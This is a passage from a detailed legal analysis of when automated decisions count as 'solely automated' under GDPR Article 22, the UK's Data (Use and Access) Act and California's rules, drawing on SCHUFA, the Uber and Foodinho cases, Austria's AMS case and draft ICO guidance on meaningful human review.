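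The CJEU disagreed after examining each condition in Article 22(1). It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The automated processing was not in dispute, since SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. To assess the effect on the person, the Court looked at how banks used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, another law firm's account, explains that the Court took this to mean that the bank "drew strongly" on the score. The score therefore had at least a similarly significant effect on OQ.

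The Court also warned of a risk of circumvention, and a resulting gap in legal protection, if the score counted as merely preparatory (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, because it would have made no decision. The bank would owe one if its refusal was itself solely automated, but it could not provide it, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

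An automated credit score is therefore itself an Article 22 decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency that produced the score then needs one of the exceptions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German provision on scoring could authorise the decision.

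The person who acts last in the chain is therefore not necessarily the one who made the decision. The bank employee who refused OQ a loan may have had full authority to grant it, but if employees in that position almost always follow the score, Article 22 still applies to the score. The judgment concerned credit agencies, but its reasoning could extend to fraud scores that lead shops to reject customers or test scores that lead employers to reject candidates.

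The Court did not define "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is ambiguous evidence of it. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because its employees defer to the score, or because the score is accurate and employees who examine the files reach the same conclusion. Either bank would refuse these applicants "in almost all cases". The Court did not have to distinguish between the two because it relied on the facts found by the Wiesbaden court, but a bank whose employees examine the files has good reason to want the difference recognised.

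### Does this stretch "decision" too far?

Calculating a probability does not affect anyone by itself. An agency can hold scores for millions of people who never apply for a loan, and in ordinary language it hasn't decided anything about them. A more practical objection is that the agency's legal position now depends on how its customers use the score. The same score could be decisive at one bank and a minor consideration at another, and the agency may be unable to tell which. The safeguards also suit a scoring agency poorly, because if OQ asks it for human intervention, somebody there can check the score but can't grant the loan.

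The CJEU could have held, more narrowly, that the bank's refusal was solely automated if its employees merely applied the score. That would have kept "decision" closer to its usual meaning and dealt with rubber-stamping, but it would not have given OQ an explanation, because the bank didn't have one to give. The agency had the information but would still have had no duty to give it to her. The Court's reply to the objection is therefore convincing where two companies share the work, even though it relies heavily on a broad reading of "decision".

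The reply doesn't help an agency that wants to know in advance whether Article 22 applies to it. The agency could require its customers by contract not to rely mainly on the score, but such a clause is little evidence of what bank employees do, just as a signature is little evidence of what a reviewer has read. To find out, the agency would have to ask its customers how often they depart from the score, and why.

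The gap in legal protection that worried the Court is much smaller when a lender builds its own model. The lender is responsible for both the score and the refusal, and has the information to explain them. A court would have less reason to treat the score as a separate decision and could just ask whether the refusal was solely automated. This is an inference from SCHUFA, which dealt with a score that one company passed to another.

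### What the organisation must explain

When a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. *SCHUFA* determined which company in a chain owes this information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU specified what the information must contain.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that an agency could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

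For the lender, that might mean telling an applicant that the refusal was based mainly on irregular income over the past six months, and that the application would have passed with €200 more a month. The applicant could then point out that the software missed a second salary. The Court tied the explanation to this purpose because people can't usefully express their view or contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

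An organisation that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot withhold it on that ground alone. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

### Rules A and B under Article 22

The refusal is a decision with a significant effect under both of the lender's rules, so the result depends on whether it was solely automated. The answers for rule B below are inferences from the reasoning in SCHUFA and WP251, because neither specifically addresses a veto window.

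| What happened to the refusal | Solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Rule A: a competent reviewer with authority assessed the relevant data and signed | No |
| Rule A: a reviewer signed without assessing it | Yes |
| Rule B: nobody opened the file before the deadline | Very probably |
| Rule B: a reviewer assessed the file and chose to let it go | Probably not, if the lender can prove it |

WP251 requires a reviewer to have authority and competence, to consider the data, and to have actual influence on the result. Reviewers under rule B meet the first two requirements, and they have 24 hours to stop any letter, so a lender could argue that a person had power over every refusal. But in the earlier example nobody opened 360 of the 600 files, and the unused power to intervene had no influence on those refusals. They also fail Bygrave's test of active assessment.

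Article 22 concerns "a decision" about a particular person, so human involvement in other applicants' decisions doesn't count. If nobody opened an applicant's file, the lender can't rely on the argument that its process as a whole involves people, even though reviewers check 40% of the files, far more than a typical quality control sample.

The lender has a better case for the files that reviewers opened and let through. WP251 does not require a signature, and someone who spends 7.5 minutes on a file and deliberately leaves it alone may well have made a decision. But the GDPR requires the organisation to demonstrate its compliance, and a lapsed deadline is not evidence that a reviewer decided anything. A log of opened files would help, but applicants who received identical letters would then have different rights, since only those whose files went unread could demand human intervention under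 Article 22(3). It would be simpler and safer to treat every refusal under rule B as solely automated.

A decision under Rule A can still count as solely automated even if someone signs it. The hurried reviewers in the earlier example had three minutes per file. If an applicant's bank statements are relevant and take five minutes to compare, those reviewers did not consider all the relevant data. Their override rate of 0.9% would not help the lender prove that they did.

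If the lender buys the score from an agency and its reviewers almost always refuse applicants who fall below a certain number, the score is probably an Article 22 decision by the agency, even if a named reviewer signs every refusal. To avoid this, the reviewers would have to give real weight to other information.

Treating rule B as solely automated does not make it unlawful. The lender could rely on the contract exception, tell applicants that software makes the decision, explain the logic and offer human intervention on request. The weakest part of its case would be showing that automation is necessary. At 7.5 minutes per file, 600 files take 75 hours, which is the work of 12 or 13 reviewers, and the lender has five. Hiring eight more would be expensive, but far less of a burden than reading tens of thousands of applications for a single job. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the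 lender doesn't need to automate its refusals.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing that weak point through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22(1) and (2). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under one of the three exceptions. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A recital would explain that a lender may automate a decision that a person could have made, and that the lender should choose the least intrusive method if several automated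 methods work equally well.

Under this wording, the fact that 13 reviewers could do the work would not count against the lender. The lender would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, but that is easier, since a lender can't make a loan without deciding whether to lend. The proposal would not change the meaning of "solely", so the standard for reviewers would stay the same, as would the safeguards in Article 22(3). But the standard for reviewers would matter less, because a lender that can easily justify full automation has less reason to pretend that people decide or to employ reviewers who really do.

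In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the digital rights network EDRi, objects to the change because, if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. The objection has merit, since a lender that promises a decision within 60 seconds has chosen to make human review impossible. The Commission's defenders can answer that the present test is uncertain and that applicants would keep the right to have a person look again, though the value of that right depends on how many people use it.

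The Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation, dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 from its first compromise draft in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. The changes returned in milder form in April. An explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that preserves the prohibition with limited exceptions and the "rights-based nature" of the current article. The clarification about contracts moved to a recital, which guides interpretation but lacks the force of an article. A Council of the EU (2026) draft from May followed the same approach. Its recital describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and adds that a lender relying on the contract exception need not show that only software could have made the decision.

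The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) focus on other parts of that position, such as pseudonymised data, cookies and breach notification, so the spring drafts remain the best guide to what the governments want for Article 22. According to The Brussels Times, negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once its members had agreed their own position. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 applies, and the lender still has to show that automating its refusals is necessary.

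## How courts and regulators have judged the human part

Much of the European case law on human reviewers comes from disputes about ride-hailing drivers. Uber and its rival Ola use software to allocate trips, set fares and detect fraud. When Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver immediately stops earning from the app, so few people doubt that a permanent deactivation is a significant decision. The disputes have mostly been about what Uber's staff did before the deactivation and whether Uber could prove it.

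### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

In February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers it had accused of fraud. The court regarded the dismissals as based solely on automated processing and gave Uber a week to undo them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the judgment offers little guidance on how much human involvement is enough, because Uber did not attend the hearing and nobody told the judges about its reviewers. When a defendant is absent, a Dutch court generally accepts the claimants' account unless the claim looks unlawful or unfounded. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Uber said it had only just learned of the case.

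Uber did defend itself in two cases that the same court decided in March 2021, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss along with a third against Ola. In one, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud wanted to know how it had reached its decisions. Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud, which could lead to a temporary block on the account. It said members of a Risk team in Kraków then investigated by hand, following internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed the account permanently.

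The district court accepted this account and held that people had made the permanent decisions. It agreed that the temporary blocks were automated but did not think they affected drivers seriously enough to fall under Article 22. On paper, Uber's process was stricter than the lender's rule A, which requires only one signature.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the permanent deactivations. Uber again said that the Kraków team had investigated every case, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges found nothing to show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. According to BDK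 Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that the decisions were based solely on automated decision-making.

The courts had therefore treated similar deactivations as automated when Uber was absent, as human when they believed Uber's description, and as automated again when appeal judges asked for evidence. Uber could reasonably object that poor records don't prove poor reviewing, since two investigators may have read every file closely without ever phoning a driver. But the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate its compliance, and only Uber could show what the investigators had done, because a driver who receives a standard message from Kraków can't prove that nobody read the file.

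A conversation with the driver would have been good evidence of human involvement, because the driver might have explained a suspicious trip in a way the software could not. But the judgment doesn't mean that a reviewer must always talk to the person affected. A lender's reviewer could show similar involvement by requesting a missing payslip or recording why the bank statements supported the refusal. A protocol that requires two people to agree shows only what they were supposed to do.

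### What the drivers won

The drivers in the 2023 appeals asked for information, so the court did not have to decide whether Uber should reinstate them. It ruled on three cases on the same day, one about deactivations, one about Uber's other systems, and one about Ola. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on all three cases, that the court largely granted the requests but refused one driver's.

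Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to information about an algorithm's logic. The court read this right as limited to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Even drivers who only wanted an explanation would therefore have no right to one under Article 15 if a person had properly reviewed their files.

Where the right did apply, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. The court rejected the companies' trade-secret argument because they could protect those secrets by withholding only part of the information.

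The other rulings concerned processes in which reviewers played little or no part. Uber's drivers asked about the systems that matched them with passengers and calculated fares in advance, while Ola's drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips. In the 2021 Ola case, the district court had already ordered the company to explain fully automated decisions to dock drivers' earnings for trips classified as invalid. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe that as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

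The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning the appeal. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Personnel Today reports that the court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The ADCU, a drivers' union that supported the case, says the explanations were meant to let workers challenge the decisions. Because the penalty was for ignoring a court order, it can't be used to estimate what a company would pay for a rubber-stamped decision.

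### The €825 million fine

The largest case so far also involved Uber, but for a different failure. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the company. The complaint came from France on behalf of 171 drivers, and the AP investigated it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP's findings covered 2018 to 2022.

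Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example when it concluded that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not mean to complete (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision). Low ratings could also lead to a suspension or, if they persisted, permanent deactivation.

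The AP found that nobody at Uber had taken part in these decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" and says that both the temporary and the permanent suspensions counted as automated decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber says the practices ended years ago (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026), and the AP agrees that the violations have stopped (Ravia and Hammer, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million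 for Fully Automated Deactivation*, 2026).

Press reports do not make Uber's position on permanent deactivations entirely clear. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that Uber says it "no longer" closes accounts by automated means alone, which implies that it once did. The wording may be the newspaper's, since Sterling reports a flat denial. The appeal judges could settle the matter by asking for the files of the 126 drivers, which ought to show who reviewed each case and when.

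Suspensions raise a harder legal question. Uber can argue that a driver who is back at work after a day has not suffered the lasting harm that Article 22 is meant to prevent, much as the district court held in 2021. It could add that a dishonest driver could keep overcharging passengers while the case awaited review. But a suspended driver loses income from the first hour and may not know when the suspension will end. Someone who reviews the case the next day can restore the account but had no influence on the decision to suspend it. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

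If the AP is right, organisations can't assume a temporary measure is harmless because a person will review it later. A lender that holds a proposed refusal for review keeps the applicant waiting, which may harm them but doesn't take away anything they already have. If its software freezes a customer's credit card until a reviewer is free, the freeze may itself be a significant decision. The lender would then need either a person to review the freeze before it takes effect or one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), with its safeguards.

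Those safeguards depend on people knowing about them, and a dispute procedure is of little use to a driver who doesn't know that software closed the account. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites AP research in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

The size of the fine depends heavily on the size of Uber. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The AP imposed 46% of that. Uber's figure of 126 drivers, which makes the fine look extraordinary, covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of people harmed, so outsiders can't judge whether the fine was proportionate to it.

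IO+ expects regulators and courts to look to the case for guidance on when a human review is only a rubber stamp. The findings made public so far offer little such guidance, because the AP found no review at all. They also don't cover permanent deactivations for fraud, the decisions Uber's Kraków team was supposed to take part in. For an organisation that employs reviewers, the 2023 appeal ruling remains the more useful precedent.

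The fine may also be overturned. Sterling reported that Uber planned to appeal, and PPC Land says Uber has done so. Uber is also still contesting the AP's 2023 and 2024 fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

The foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands over Uber's automated pay and trip allocation. In the claim, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation argues that the software makes these decisions without human intervention and that no exception in Article 22 applies. Uber can hardly have a person review every trip offer, so the case is more likely to depend on whether the effects are significant and whether the automation is necessary for the contract.

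### A lender that automated its refusals

A company can avoid arguments about its human reviewers by accepting that software makes its decisions, but it then has to meet the other requirements for automated decisions. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over credit card applications. The company's software had rejected several customers despite their good credit standing, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked why.

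The company broke the law by failing to explain its automated refusals. The commissioner did not object to automated refusals as such, and the company did not escape liability by claiming that an employee had approved them. Its cooperation with the investigation and improvements to its procedures reduced the fine.

This is the closest of these cases to the lender with 600 refusals a day. If that lender treats its refusals as solely automated, it might make sense to move some reviewers from the queue to writing to applicants. Those reviewers would need to know which facts the model relied on, since a letter saying only that the application did not meet the lender's criteria would repeat the Hamburg company's mistake.

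### Foodinho's delivery riders

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, got into trouble twice over how it managed its riders. Its software gave each rider an "excellence" score, and riders with higher scores could book the better shifts first. Riders with low scores kept their jobs but had less choice of when to work, and so less chance to earn.

In 2021, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Among other violations, the company had not given riders a way to obtain human intervention, express their views or contest decisions made by its scoring system. A Milan court annulled the fine over its size, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in 2023.

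A second investigation followed the death of a 26-year-old rider in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After the death, the platform sent an automated message saying it had deactivated the rider's account for breaking the terms and conditions. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million, again partly for making automated decisions about riders, including blocking and deactivating their accounts, without the required safeguards.

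The software had recorded that an order had not arrived, and the deactivation may have followed correctly from its rules. A better score could not have explained why the rider had not delivered the order, but anyone who had asked would have stopped the message. Putting a person at the end of the same process would not have been enough, because a reviewer who saw only the missed delivery and the proposed deactivation might have approved it.

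The Foodinho decisions also show that an organisation can affect someone's livelihood without closing their account. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a comparison of European decisions that includes Foodinho, Uber and Ola, distinguishes between not selecting someone for one transaction and changing their standing within a system. On its analysis, losing a single order would not be a significant decision, but a lower ranking that limits future work could be. It also argues that a series of small automated steps can together have a significant effect. That argument makes sense for a rider whose income depends on hundreds of allocations, but it leaves companies unsure at what point in the series they need a reviewer.

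### Austria's job seekers

In the Austrian case, a court accepted that people made the decisions even though software had assessed everyone first. The public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a system that took data such as age, education, health restrictions and employment history, estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work, and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. The AMS meant to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, so someone classified wrongly could miss out on a training course.

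An AMS counsellor would see the result, discuss it with the job seeker and decide what support to offer. The counsellor could also change the classification. The AMS argued that its system was therefore only an aid.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system as of January 2021, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely adopt the result. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It relied on the counsellors' power to make the final decision and on the guidelines and training meant to stop them from accepting the classification uncritically. The court did not consider the decisions solely automated just because some counsellors might accept it uncritically anyway.

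This reasoning has some merit. The system was not yet in full use, so nobody could measure how often counsellors would depart from its scores, and banning every system whose users might become careless would leave few in operation. But training people to question a score doesn't mean that they will have the time or confidence to do it. The Federal Administrative Court judged the counsellors' intended role, much as the Amsterdam district court judged the intended role of the Kraków team.

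In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the judgment aside. It held that calculating a job seeker's chances could itself be an automated decision if the result largely determined what the counsellor did, even if the counsellor had formal authority over the decision. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether the result had that effect.

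The ruling also matters to organisations that build their own models. Unlike the companies in SCHUFA, the AMS both calculated the score and acted on it, yet the Austrian court applied the same reasoning. So the lender can't count on a court to treat the lender's own score as only a preliminary step.

### Where the authorities disagree

The Amsterdam district court thought that a temporary block was too minor to fall under Article 22, while the AP has treated temporary suspensions as significant. Neither view is settled law, and Uber's appeal may help decide between them. For platform work, EU legislation is moving towards the AP's view. IO+ points to the Platform Work Directive, which member states are still writing into national law. The directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It does not cover lenders, but once the rule applies,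 a delivery company could not rely on the district court's view of brief suspensions.

Courts have also differed over how far to trust an organisation's description of its own process. Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted that staff had enough authority, guidelines and training, and the Amsterdam district court accepted an account of what the Risk team did. Higher courts overturned both judgments, one because the evidence was missing and the other because the legal test had changed. The reversals suggest that a job description and a manual are a weak defence without records of actual cases, though they don't prove that a real reviewer cannot satisfy a court.

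A third disagreement is whether people have a right to an explanation when a reviewer was involved in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 to solely automated decisions. Metikoš contrasts this with a 2020 case in which the Austrian data protection authority granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. Under the Dutch approach, an applicant could learn less about the score if someone gave the refusal a brief but genuine review than if nobody reviewed it.

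The AP has tried to clarify the standard for reviewers. In March 2025, it consulted on draft guidance under which assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The second requirement is harder to meet. Under rule A, the lender's hurried reviewers sometimes overrule the algorithm, but not in most of the cases that warrant it.

### The facts that counted

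*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that human review is nominal if reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. The cases suggest that reviewers need both, but that having both may not be enough. No single fact in the table below would guarantee that a court accepts a process as human.

| Fact | How it mattered |
|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the output | Austrian counsellors had it. This helped persuade the first court, but the Supreme Administrative Court also wanted to know how far the score determined what they did. |
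| Training and criteria | The AMS had guidelines and training against uncritical acceptance. The regulator considered the risk of routine acceptance too high, while the first court was satisfied. |
| Information beyond the score | Uber's drivers had no chance to give their side. Foodinho's software closed the account of a rider who had died. |
| Time | No ruling turned on reading time alone. In the Uber suspensions, the timing of review mattered more, because the driver lost income before anyone looked. |
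| Records of individual reviews | Uber described its Risk team's work but could not show the appeal court that the team had done more than a symbolic check. |
| Actual departures | Uber gave no figures for cases in which contact with a driver had informed the final decision. In SCHUFA, banks' refusal of low scorers "in almost all cases" counted against the agency. |

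## The tests in UK, Californian and EU AI law

Article 22 of the GDPR left courts to decide what a reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Newer rules in the UK, California and the EU are more specific, but some depend on what the reviewer did with the individual case and others on what the reviewer was able to do. A refusal sent automatically after 24 hours, without the reviewer opening it, fails the first kind of test but may pass the second.

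### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026).

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU regulators had already interpreted "solely" this way, so the definition changes little, but anyone applying the test must now consider how far profiling produced the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully.

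The consequences of the definition have changed much more. In the EU, a significant decision that is solely automated is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies. In the UK, an organisation can now make most such decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decisions it has made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

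A UK lender therefore no longer has to show that automating its refusals is necessary, which was the weakest part of its case under EU law. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it can't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a new category of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which organisations don't have to weigh the effect on individuals.

The old prohibition also still applies to sensitive data. A solely automated significant decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the lender's model uses bank payments that reveal an applicant's health or religion, the lender may again need a reviewer who actually makes the decision.

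Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations declaring whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular cases. A minister could declare that a 24-hour veto window counts, or that a signature given within ten seconds of opening a file does not. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but normally can't amend them.

The Act sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto window provides that opportunity even if nobody uses it. Parliament therefore had wording under which passive approval would be enough, but chose to require involvement in the taking of the decision everywhere else. That is a good argument against treating an unused veto as a human decision under Article 22A, though no court appears to have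 ruled on the question.

For police and other law enforcement bodies, the Act uses the same definition of "solely automated" but covers only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies can leave out the safeguards where, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn of the reconsideration, so nobody outside the organisation is well placed to notice if it is a formality.

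### The ICO's five criteria

The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO proposed an answer in draft guidance on 31 March 2026, under which a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
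- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should use it for every decision about a person. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to that person, while a reviewer can still change it. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Entering the data does not count as involvement. Neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone makes an application.

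The draft rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. By that standard, the 360 refusals that nobody opens under the lender's rule B are solely automated. The EU guidelines address rule B less directly.

One of the ICO's examples closely resembles the lender's case. A bank's software profiles customers and decides in real time whether to offer them a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. That counts as a human decision, but it is an easy case because the manager can check a list of arrival times in a minute and may know that the employee had agreed a later start. A credit score built from hundreds of transactions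 is much harder to review, and the draft doesn't specify a reading time or override rate that would show the reviewer had done it.

Organisations can also fall outside the rules because their software makes no decision. In the ICO's view, a system that accepts some types of payment card and rejects others only applies a rule that a person has already set. The lender could make the same argument about a rule that rejects applicants under 18, but not about one that rejects everyone with a score below 600. Although a manager chose that threshold, the model has to evaluate each applicant to produce the score.

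It is now easier to automate a significant decision in the UK, but the ICO may count more decisions as significant. The examples in its draft guidance include "nudging" teenagers towards unhealthy eating and setting prices dynamically. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* suggests that these examples prepare for the rules to cover more decisions.

The ICO had not published its final guidance by mid-November 2026, so it may still change the five criteria. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicted publication in the summer, after the consultation closed on 29 May. But the ICO's publication schedule, *Technology*, gave the date as winter 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on the subject, which Mondaq does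 not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

### Employers who thought their managers were deciding

The ICO published a study of recruitment, *Recruitment rewired*, alongside the draft. More than 30 employers talked to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used software to score candidates' written applications, interview answers or psychometric tests. Most said the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked who went through to the next stage.

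The ICO concluded that in practice many of the tools were making solely automated decisions. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

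In one case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate and can see all their answers, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had full authority and clicked the button for each.

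The neglect is easy to understand in an example from the chapter *Key findings*, in which a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours, and a manager can find 100 good people near the top of the list. The successful candidates therefore get a human decision, while the rejected ones, who have more reason to want one, get an automated decision. A lender that sends its reviewers only the proposed refusals at least has them review the people who stand to lose.

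Because these employers did not think they were automating decisions, they had not set up the safeguards the law required for such decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection or asking for a person to review it, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on. But most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague, so candidates might not have known that a score could end their application.

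The study gives better evidence of how employers misdescribe their processes than of how often they do. The ICO did not conduct an audit or report how many of the employers had token reviewers. It also did not examine outcomes, so the study can't show that anyone suitable missed out on a job this way. For a rough idea of scale, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

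These findings fit poorly with the ICO's own draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). It reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that true use is low because those systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study used the same label, and the ICO did not accept it. The assessment also cites a survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The manager who glances at red candidates could truthfully claim to check outputs, and might well describe the checking as significant.

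### California's three conditions

California's rules come from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The rules received final approval on 22 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Businesses must also report to the agency by 1 April 2028 on the risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, according to the National Law Review.

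The rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes as technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Substantially replacing it means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

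- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition goes further than the ICO's list, which refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. The Californian reviewer must also analyse relevant information that the software may never have used. If a payslip that would overturn a refusal is in another department's inbox, a reviewer could consider all the data the model used and still fail to meet the condition. California's conditions are binding regulations, while the ICO's list is draft guidance. However, California's definition does not require a record of each review, so a business that met it could have trouble proving so.

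The agency's first version, the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would have covered many more decisions because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, where a score counted as a decision because banks drew strongly on it. The agency dropped the phrase from the final rules. A Californian reviewer can therefore give the score great weight and the decision will still fall outside the rules, provided the reviewer analyses the score and the other relevant information. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency also changed the risk assessment requirements, deleting language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

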